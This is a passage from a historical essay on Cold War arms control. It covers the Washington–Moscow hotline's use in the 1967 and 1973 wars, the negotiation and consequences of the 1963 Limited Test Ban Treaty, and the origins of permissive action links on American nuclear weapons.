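Some of these messages affected what the other side did. Egypt claimed that American aircraft had taken part in the attack, and Soviet newspapers repeated the charge. American diplomats had complained with little result. When Johnson objected over the hotline and suggested that Kosygin check where the American carriers were, the Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which had seen no American planes in the fighting. The accusations then disappeared from the Soviet press. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that he was sending forces to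 the scene only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Without an explanation, Moscow might have misread the movement, and the line was meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

On June 10, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria despite a cease-fire, Kosygin warned over the hotline that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". The American ambassador to Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained those words. According to the CIA director's recollection in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left the meeting early to press the Israeli ambassador for a cease-fire. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet toward the Syrian coast but made no counter-threats in his replies. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little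 over three hours, and by then the fighting was ending.

Historians disagree about why Israel stopped. A History News Network article by one of the historians who think Moscow planned to intervene treats the threat as a successful deterrent. Miller attributes the halt at least partly to Israel having just finished taking the Golan Heights. Either way, the hotline gave Johnson a clear and authentic warning that his officials acted on within the hour, but it also made that morning more dangerous.

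Speed also had drawbacks. That same day, a KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention. By the time they met, the leaders had already settled the matter. If the leaders' exchange had gone badly, the Soviets would have learned too late how determined the Americans were.

In their 2017 article, Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline only partly eased tensions. It went unused for more than three weeks before the Six-Day War, when it might have helped, and they suspect that Kosygin's first message was drafted in advance to buy time for the Arab armies.

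### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. By then ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline, and Nixon and Brezhnev knew each other fairly well. They exchanged 30 messages that month, 22 through ordinary channels and eight by hotline.

Brezhnev first used the hotline on October 23, when Israel kept fighting after a cease-fire he had negotiated with the Americans. Nixon replied quickly, took responsibility for Israel's conduct, and agreed to a second UN resolution despite reservations about the text. They exchanged five messages that day. On October 24, Brezhnev sent the most dangerous message of the war through ordinary channels, warning that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own, and the United States put its forces on a higher alert.

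Late on October 26 Brezhnev used the hotline again. He complained about the alert but made no new threat, and asked Nixon to honor his promises. Nixon answered at one in the morning and again seven hours later, when he reported that Israel had let a supply convoy through to a surrounded Egyptian army.

In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon argue that leaders chose the hotline, although it was slower, because it had come to stand for good faith. They argue that a leader who used it was asking his rival to set suspicion aside for the length of the crisis, and that the rival usually did. They now read Kosygin's opening message of June 1967, which they had earlier treated as a probable diversion, as an attempt to build trust. The messages of 1973 fit the idea quite well, since Brezhnev turned to the hotline when he had begun to doubt Nixon. But Simon and Simon studied only two crises, both of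 which ended in cooperation, and had few Soviet documents. They also accept that deterrence and pressure on Israel mattered. The hotline probably made some difference in 1967, but it is hard to name a decision in 1973 that would have been different without it.

### Additions in 1971, 1984 and 1987

In 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The delegations set up one working group on nuclear accidents and another on the hotline, and on September 30, 1971, their governments signed an agreement on each.

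The hotline agreement replaced the radio circuit with two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, which came into service in January 1978. Under the accident measures agreement, each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and to improve them as it saw fit, but neither could inspect the other's. Each would immediately tell the other about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. They would also give notice of planned missile launches that went beyond their own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages of this kind were to go by hotline, which gave the line a more definite purpose.

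The next improvement came at one of the worst points in the rivalry. In May 1983, two months after he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines, which could send maps and photographs. The idea came from a study Congress had ordered in that year's defense authorization act. The two governments signed an agreement in July 1984.

Schelling complained that year that the hotline had not led to many other preparations for calming a crisis. William Ury, a negotiation scholar, proposed a joint center in 1985 where officers from both countries would work on crises together. In September 1987 the governments agreed to a more modest plan, with a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, connected by a link that opened in April 1988. The hotline is reserved for leaders in an emergency, but the centers work around the clock at a lower level.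 They exchange the routine notifications that arms control agreements require, so their staffs deal with each other when nothing is wrong. Both the hotline and the centers outlived the Soviet Union, and other rivals have copied the hotline, including the United States and China in 1998.

### How much the hotline proves

The hotline counts against the claim that security framing makes cooperation impossible, because the two governments still saw each other as mortal threats when they agreed to it. Tension had eased since October 1962, and they signed a partial nuclear test ban in the summer of 1963, but both kept building missiles aimed at each other.

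It is less certain that both security establishments accepted the line. American officers reportedly resisted the idea, and Crypto Museum reports that military advisers on both sides did not want their leaders to talk directly. But the recorded American complaint was about being left out, not about helping the enemy. Once the president decided, the Joint Chiefs ran the terminal and the National Security Agency made the keys. There is much less evidence about what Soviet generals thought.

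A defender of the claim could reply that the hotline required too little of either side to prove much. Neither side gave up a weapon or a military secret. Nobody needed inspectors, because each side could tell that the other was keeping the agreement from the test messages it received every two hours. The hotline had none of the features that had defeated the proposals of 1946 to 1958. It therefore refutes only the most extreme form of the impossibility claim. It is no evidence against the confinement claim, which predicts agreements like this one that reduce risk without limiting weapons.

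Both leaders had been interested in a hotline since 1960, and a teleprinter line would have cost about as little in 1958 as it did in 1963. They agreed to one only after a crisis in which slow messages frightened them both, when the Americans offered the link separately from other proposals. Even a measure that costs almost nothing can apparently wait for years if it is tied to a grand program or if the danger still seems abstract.

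Miller thinks hotlines are worth having but does not expect too much of them. He calls the Washington–Moscow line "simply a conduit", which can carry a threat as easily as a reassurance. During the 1971 India–Pakistan war, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, used it to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leaders could also use it to deceive, or not use it at all if they see no reason to. In November 1979, when American warning systems falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack, apparently no one used the hotline.

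Miller compares the hotline to an insurance policy, because it may never be needed but costs very little and might prevent an enormous loss. Schelling wanted a line partly so that the two leaders could stop a nuclear war that neither had intended, but the strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that the hotline would probably not survive long enough in such a war for them to use it.

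## The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963, about six weeks after the hotline agreement. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The hotline had not required either side to give up a weapon or a secret, whereas the treaty ended a kind of testing that generals in both the United States and the Soviet Union had fought to keep. The treaty is therefore a better test of the confinement claim, which holds that governments preoccupied with national security can agree on measures against accidents and nothing more.

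### Fallout

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its testers expected a yield of about 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it yielded 15, roughly a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion pulverized coral and drew it into the fireball, and the coral fell downwind as radioactive dust, or fallout. A U.S. military analysis from May 1954, declassified and published in Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), estimated that the fallout endangered human life across about 5,000 square miles. The dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

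Very large explosions also threw debris into the upper atmosphere, and it came down over months and years all around the world. The isotope that worried people most was strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium and passes from grass to milk to children's bones. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built and tested American nuclear weapons, denied that fallout did any harm, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium in food. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis asked parents to mail in their children's baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported that the later a child was born, the more strontium-90 the teeth contained. (An American government study of 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths from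 cancer in the United States.)

The campaign influenced Eisenhower's government mainly by creating a diplomatic problem. Eisenhower complained in May 1954 that everyone seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and thought a pause in testing might put pressure on the Russians. In April 1958 his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told a panel of advisers that the country risked losing Japan, Germany and Britain as allies if it kept refining its weapons without offering arms control.

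### The Conference of Experts and the moratorium

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not want to follow without a way to verify compliance, and they agreed with Khrushchev to ask scientists whether one existed. The scientists met in Geneva that summer as the Conference of Experts and compared four ways to detect tests: sampling the air, listening for pressure waves, recording radio pulses and measuring ground tremors. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

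The Surprise Attack Conference, which met in the same city in November, could not even agree on an agenda. The experts who met that summer had an easier job because they could answer their question with physics. They left the political issues unsettled, including who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors.

Eisenhower offered a one-year halt in August 1958, the day after the Geneva experts finished their study of how to detect nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rushed through a last round of tests, opened negotiations on October 31 and soon stopped testing. The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, and it made American officials uneasy. In April 1961 the director of the CIA told Kennedy that it would be "a matter of luck" to catch a small Soviet test.

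Weapons laboratories and generals in the United States wanted to resume nuclear testing, and the Soviet military pressed Khrushchev to do the same. Khrushchev resumed first, on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Two months later the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion and atmospheric tests in April 1962. "They had spit in our eye three times," he told Adlai Stevenson, his UN ambassador, who disliked the decision. The two countries set off more than 200 nuclear explosions in 1961 and 1962.

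### Why small underground tests were hard to detect

A government can hardly hide an explosion in the open air. The wind carries radioactive debris to places where aircraft can collect it, and distant instruments pick up the pressure wave and the radio pulse. Underwater microphones can hear an explosion across an ocean. Explosions in deep space were harder to detect in 1963, but they were very expensive, and the United States was about to launch satellites to look for their radiation. In September 1961 Kennedy said in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* that existing means of detection were adequate for atmospheric tests, and he asked for no controls beyond these national technical means.

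Rock traps the debris from an underground nuclear test, so analysts have only the shaking of the ground to distinguish the test from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first movement at every seismometer is away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves outward at some stations and inward at others. When the event is small, background noise hides this first movement, and explosions and earthquakes look much the same.

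After American underground tests in the fall of 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that many more earthquakes would resemble explosions than the experts had thought. The United States announced this in January 1959, a few months after accepting the experts' findings. The Soviet delegation called it a diversion, and Dulles admitted that it would look like a breach of faith. The analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists correctly challenged the figures, but the work was so highly classified that Americans took several years to find the mistake. Secrecy in the name of national security directly damaged the talks by delaying the correction.

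Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, also warned that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a big enough cavity, where the hot gas would expand before it reached the walls and push on them more gently. In theory this could weaken the signal 200-fold, making a 100-kiloton explosion look like half a kiloton. A 10-kiloton test would have required a hole of about a million cubic meters, and some of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anybody could dig one. But the theory was sound, and it gave opponents of a ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller, an argument that no monitoring system would ever be good enough. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that reliable control of small tests would mean inspecting about 1,715 tremors a year.

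### The dispute over inspections

The Americans thought that inspecting a modest number of suspicious tremors would deter cheating. A team would visit each chosen site and look for disturbed earth, drilling equipment or traces of radioactive gas. The two sides agreed fairly early that a fixed annual quota would avoid arguments over each visit, but then disagreed about its size for three years.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
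|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | none, by November |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 (Kennedy would have settled for 5) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | some, number left open | none |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, of which American officials expected about 100 a year. If inspectors chose at random and always recognized a test site, a state that tested once would have an 80 percent chance of escaping detection, but a state that tested ten times would have only about an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power). With three inspections for 100 tremors, the state that tested ten times would escape about 74 percent of the time, and with five, about 60 percent. In practice, inspectors would have used seismic records to choose better than at random, but they might also have failed to find evidence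 at a test site. By 1962 American research had shown that there were fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than expected, which improved the odds of detection under any quota.

By this reckoning, the gap between three inspections and Kennedy's private minimum of five was not very large. Both sides may have cared more about what inspectors would be allowed to do than how often they came. Khrushchev also felt cheated. He believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat in October 1962 that two to four inspections would be enough, and he thought he was making a concession when he accepted two or three. Dean denied saying this, and the American interpreter backed him.

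Khrushchev's deeper objection to inspections, as to Open Skies, was that they would be used for spying. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". He told the British ambassador in March 1963 that Western scientists wanted inspections in order to bring spies into the country. American officials had given him some reason to think so. In 1959 Eisenhower had spoken of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, apart from catching violations.

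The American armed forces had the opposite objection. In April 1963 Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* that the draft comprehensive ban would let the Soviet Union make significant progress through secret tests too small to detect, while the United States complied. The Chiefs headed the armed services, and senators were likely to listen to them. An inspection quota that satisfied the Chiefs would have been far higher than Khrushchev could accept.

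### Leaving underground tests out

John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, had proposed a way around these obstacles in January 1959. His plan would ban atmospheric tests but allow underground ones until someone solved the verification problem. McCone did not favor a test ban and wanted his laboratories to keep testing. Dulles rejected the plan because the Soviets could use it to break off the talks and blame the United States.

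In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which the Soviet Union turned down in favor of a comprehensive ban. In early 1960 the negotiators came close to a compromise that would have banned underground tests above roughly 20 kilotons and temporarily halted smaller ones. They left the number of inspections and the length of the halt to a summit in Paris, which collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1. Kennedy and Macmillan offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961 and a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater in August 1962. Khrushchev refused both.

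On July 2, 1963, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev finally proposed a three-environment ban himself. Two weeks later, the Joint Chiefs assessed the speech in a memorandum published as the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). In June they had insisted that a comprehensive ban would need adequate on-site verification. They now wrote that this requirement was "no longer applicable" if underground tests stayed legal. The negotiators had not agreed on a level of inspection. Leaving underground tests out of the ban made such an agreement unnecessary, because tests in the other three environments could be detected from outside the country.

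The treaty had a considerable drawback. It banned only tests that each side could already detect from a distance, so laboratories could go on developing weapons.

### The Moscow talks

Kennedy had prepared for the treaty with a speech at American University in Washington on June 10, 1963. He asked Americans to reexamine their attitude to the Soviet Union, said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and announced talks in Moscow. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, contributed to the text. According to the State Department, Khrushchev later called the speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

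Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman, who had been ambassador to Moscow during the Second World War, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, his science minister. They met Khrushchev on July 15 and settled the main question that afternoon. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev said at once he would not accept even a single inspection, and withdrew the two or three he had offered earlier. Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy. Khrushchev compared this to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested that someone could stay in the room to watch the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. But he was ready to sign a three-environment ban, because it involved no inspection.

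Several other matters could have prevented an agreement. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which the Americans disliked because it might imply recognition of East Germany. His draft also mentioned France, which had been testing nuclear weapons since 1960 and was not part of the negotiations. In 1962 the Soviet Union had refused to separate the hotline from general disarmament, but this time Khrushchev did not insist on his additional demands. He agreed to drop the reference to France, and the communiqué promised only further discussion of the non-aggression pact.

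The withdrawal clause took more work. Harriman wanted a right to leave the treaty if another country set off a nuclear explosion. Washington had countries such as China in mind, but Moscow would have taken the same words to mean French tests. Gromyko refused to let the clause mention nuclear explosions. They agreed that a country could withdraw, with three months' notice, if "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty endangered its supreme interests. The negotiators initialed the text on July 25, after ten days of talks.

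### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

Kennedy needed 67 votes in the Senate, and he could lose them if the Joint Chiefs testified against him. In April the Chiefs had told McNamara that only an energetic program of tests "in all environments" could secure American superiority. At a White House meeting on July 9, Taylor was still questioning the value of an atmospheric ban. Kennedy told him the matter was decided, but Taylor kept arguing, without success.

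The Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* gives the final position of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and that the United States would not catch up under the treaty. They expected the Soviets to catch up in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. They did not worry much about cheating because they thought it could make little difference to the overall military balance. On these military grounds alone, they considered the treaty's disadvantages real but tolerable.

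The Chiefs asked for four safeguards:

- a comprehensive and aggressive program of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's negotiators, later called this a high price. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended that requirement in 1993. The last safeguard made the treaty easier to enforce, but the first ensured that the treaty would not slow weapons development much.

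The statement also shows that the Chiefs' view of their adversary had not softened. They feared that "euphoria" would weaken the West, and they wrote that "militant Communism remains committed to the destruction of our society". They supported the treaty because they thought the United States would be safer with it, provided the country got the safeguards.

The administration defended the treaty in the same terms. McNamara told senators on August 13 that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" and that the treaty would help keep them that way, according to Realtime 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*. In September, Kennedy agreed to assure Congress that the treaty would not halt American nuclear development, according to Papers Past's *Senate Begins Debate*.

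Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and had directed one of the two main weapons laboratories, was the best-known witness against the treaty. Rochester's Democrat and Chronicle (1963) reported his warning that ratification would have "grave consequences for the free world". He believed the Soviets might have gained a decisive lead in understanding the effects of nuclear weapons from their 1961 tests, and that the treaty would prevent the United States from catching up. Such knowledge mattered most for missile defense, because a nuclear explosion high in the air can blind radar, and nobody can study that effect in underground tests. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, also opposed the treaty. So did John Stennis and Richard Russell, two powerful senators on the Armed Services Committee, but the Federation of American Scientists thought they had declared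 their opposition too late to change many votes. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, announced his support for the treaty.

Teller's argument was reasonable given its premises, and the Chiefs conceded part of it, but they thought the lost knowledge would not decide a war. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### China as a common problem

The Chiefs also supported the treaty because it could deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China. They wrote that this would be a major political achievement and would compensate for technical losses. Mao Zedong's government had quarreled openly with Moscow and was close to its first nuclear test. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would threaten American influence throughout Asia, and he hoped that Khrushchev was worried too.

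*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) describes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs considered how to make China accept a test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants, and the Chiefs thought joint measures with the Soviet Union offered the best chance. At a White House meeting on June 21, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that if the two powers could get together, the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Government censors cut the remark from the official published record, but it later came out in the diary of the AEC chairman, Glenn Seaborg, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

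The Soviets would not discuss any of this. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin had brushed the subject aside in May. When Harriman asked about China on July 15, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking. He later said that the Chinese would become more restrained once they had the bomb. Soviet leaders probably felt otherwise in private. Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence report, judged that they clearly opposed China getting the bomb.

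*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* describes another way Harriman thought Khrushchev might want to use the treaty against China. On July 18, Harriman was piecing together a theory that Khrushchev hoped to get nearly every country to sign, which would isolate China in the eyes of the poorer nations whose support both Communist powers wanted. The foreign editor of *Pravda* had told him much the same, but Harriman called the theory too nebulous to act on.

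The two governments therefore shared an interest in embarrassing China, and perhaps in slowing its nuclear program, but never agreed to cooperate on either. China complained in August that the treaty would "consolidate their nuclear monopoly", according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). It tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. The Soviet Union had its own worries about proliferation, chiefly West Germany and an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with European crews, and each superpower hoped the treaty would restrain the other's allies.

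### Which argument produced the treaty

Concern for humanity explains why the test-ban negotiation happened. Without fallout, few people outside governments would have cared where a bomb went off. This concern also helps explain why leaders would accept a ban on atmospheric tests alone, since that was enough to end the contamination people feared. Khrushchev told Harriman that a partial ban would only assure the public that nobody would poison the air further, though he added that this would be a big thing.

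But fallout cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963. The offers of April 1959 and September 1961 would also have reduced fallout, and Khrushchev rejected them when the public was just as frightened. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (1963), Taylor asked why the Russians wanted the treaty at that point. A few days later, the CIA told the Chiefs that the Soviets were motivated by non-proliferation, hostility to China, and the hope that calmer relations in Europe would allow cuts in defense spending. The Cuban crisis had also frightened both leaders. The Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests, and Khrushchev told Harriman there had already been enough tests.

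Security officials judged the terms almost entirely by national advantage, but they disagreed about which side had it. McNamara was sure that a ban would preserve an American lead, whereas the Chiefs saw a Soviet lead in large weapons but considered it tolerable. This disagreement may even have helped, because one government can think it has done well without its rival having lost. The 1946 plans had failed partly because it was obvious which side would be exposed first. In 1963 both sides stopped the same kinds of tests on the same day, and both could continue testing underground.

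The two kinds of argument that Sears treated as competitors worked together here. Public fear for human health made atmospheric tests politically damaging, and officials who thought about the national interest then decided that they could do without them. This is moderate evidence against the confinement claim. The armed forces gave up tests that they had called essential four months earlier, including experiments that they could not repeat underground, but underground testing remained a legal substitute for most of the rest. The two governments failed to agree on a ban on all testing, which would have required the armed forces to give up much more. There is little direct evidence of what Soviet generals thought of the bargain.

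### What happened to fallout and testing

Fallout dropped sharply after the treaty. Radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid, decays within weeks, and strontium-90 stopped accumulating. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's annual dose from weapons tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and had dropped to about 0.005 by the end of the century. France and China never signed the treaty. France conducted about 50 atmospheric tests over the South Pacific, and China conducted 23, the last in 1980.

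Both countries tested more often after the treaty, on average, than before it. The United States carried out roughly 700 underground tests up to 1992, and the Soviet Union almost 500 up to 1990. Some of these explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders, which the treaty forbade. American officials noted Soviet "technical violations" but kept them quiet, and the Soviets did the same with American violations, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Both governments evidently thought preserving the treaty mattered more than protesting the leaks in public.

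Critics concluded that the treaty had helped the arms race as much as it had restrained it. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) called it the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". Burr and Montford also think that it helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. The argument has considerable merit. Most campaigners had objected to fallout, so they had less reason to campaign once the explosions moved underground. The Joint Chiefs' safeguards also gave the laboratories a standing claim on money for more tests. Still, the critics have to assume that a comprehensive ban was achievable, even though in July 1963 Khrushchev would not allow a single inspector and the Chiefs would not accept a ban without inspectors.

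Others see the treaty as a step toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In February 1963, analysts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought a test ban would not be much of an obstacle to a determined country, but they expected it to improve the chances of other measures. More than 100 countries signed the 1963 treaty, and the preamble of the 1968 treaty recalls the earlier treaty's promise to seek an end to all tests. Kennedy had feared in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but the actual number was well under ten.

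The link between the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty is plausible but loose. When Harriman raised non-proliferation in Moscow, Khrushchev and Gromyko showed no interest, and serious progress had to wait until the United States gave up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet. The first Chinese nuclear test probably added urgency as well. In July 1978, American officials were still telling President Carter that he needed a comprehensive test ban to strengthen the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the National Security Archive. Negotiators finished a comprehensive ban in 1996, which the United States and China have signed but not ratified.

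## Permissive action links and the sharing of nuclear safety technology

In June 1962, while American and Soviet negotiators were still arguing over inspections for a test ban, Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. Six months later a Pentagon official discussed such safeguards in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. The United States did want Soviet weapons to be safer, but it gave away much less than writers on AI now often imply when they cite this as a case of a country giving safety technology to its enemy. When China asked for help with its own locks thirty years later, the United States refused.

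### What the locks do

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The code normally comes from a higher headquarters, along with the order to use the weapon. Without the code, a thief or an officer acting without orders could not set off the weapon.

*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, New York Times, 2007) reports that most of these locks disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes. Some can also wreck the warhead. Designers bury a modern lock deep inside the weapon so that it is hard to bypass, which also makes it hard to explain the lock without explaining the weapon. Other devices guard against accidents. For example, sensors can keep a missile's warhead from arming until they detect the acceleration and free fall of a real flight.

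### American weapons on allied soil

In the 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Western Europe, many of them for allied aircraft and missiles. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured the bases to see how custody worked in practice. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later recalled seeing a single young American soldier with a rifle guarding German planes that carried American bombs.

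The committee concluded that custody was largely a fiction. It also worried about sabotage at the Jupiter missile sites in Italy and opposed a plan to put 15 more Jupiters in Turkey, partly because Turkish politics were unstable.

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND Corporation memorandum, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors. Fred Iklé, a sociologist, was as interested in the people who handled the bombs as in the bombs. In a later recollection, reprinted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he wrote that deterrence cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman, and that in the 1950s a single airman might have had access to a weapon. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, built a prototype lock and showed it to the Joint Committee in 1961.

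Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans to install locks on them, according to the National Security Archive. They feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one, and the Soviet Union had little to do with the decision. In a lecture on the locks, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people the locks were meant to stop, but identifies control over allies as the original motive.

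Some military advisers were less worried. In October 1961 a task force under General Earle Partridge told Kennedy that American forces' weapons already had adequate safeguards against accidental detonation and seizure, according to the memorandum *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. By May 1, 1962, the date of the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, Kennedy had decided to resume deliveries to allied forces.

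### Kennedy's order

Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6 in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stop a single deranged person
2. satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
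4. make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing precautions at least partly dealt with the first problem. Solving the last one required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers had not yet developed. The available equipment was fairly crude. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock with a numerical code, and some older bombs would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap.

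Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options. It covered the weapons of American and allied forces in NATO, including those on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The narrowest option would have covered only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert, for $2.9 million.

Many officers disliked the locks because a weapon might fail when they needed it, or the code might never reach them. Wiesner replied that the devices were too simple to make the weapons less reliable, and that any headquarters able to send an order to fire could send the code with it. In an emergency, a commander could give the code to the American custodians in advance, making the weapons as ready as before. This made the locks easier for the armed forces to accept, but it also meant that the protection depended on who held the code.

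The PAL program moved quickly at first. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it ahead of nearly everything else. But the order applied to weapons for NATO, and the rest of the arsenal took much longer. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had no PALs, and equipping them took another two years. The Navy resisted longest, and its missile submarines did not need a code from outside until the late 1990s.

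### Eight zeros

The best-known story about the locks concerns the Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s according to the National Park Service, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set their unlock code to 00000000. He thought its generals worried more about delay in wartime than about an unauthorized launch. In January 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

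Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition required crews to keep the eight switches on the launch panel at zero under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had a crew member turn a switch, with no step for entering any other number. The command's official history for 1977 describes new equipment that removed the code from the launch center, so that crews would have to receive it with their orders. The command made this change so that one of the two officers could sleep during a shift.

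Blair seems to be right on the main point. Until 1977 a crew had everything the panel required, whether or not one calls a row of zeros a code, though crews still had to work together and other launch centers could intervene. The episode is better evidence of how an armed service can install a safeguard it dislikes and leave it without effect than of disobedience to Kennedy, which is how people often tell it. His order of June 1962 covered weapons for NATO, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on those missiles until a feasibility study was finished. The panel was also part of the launch controls, whereas a PAL in the strict sense is usually part of the weapon. If the American government could overlook an ineffective safeguard in its own forces for years, it had little chance of knowing what the Soviet Union did with any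 advice about locks.

### What the United States told the Soviet Union

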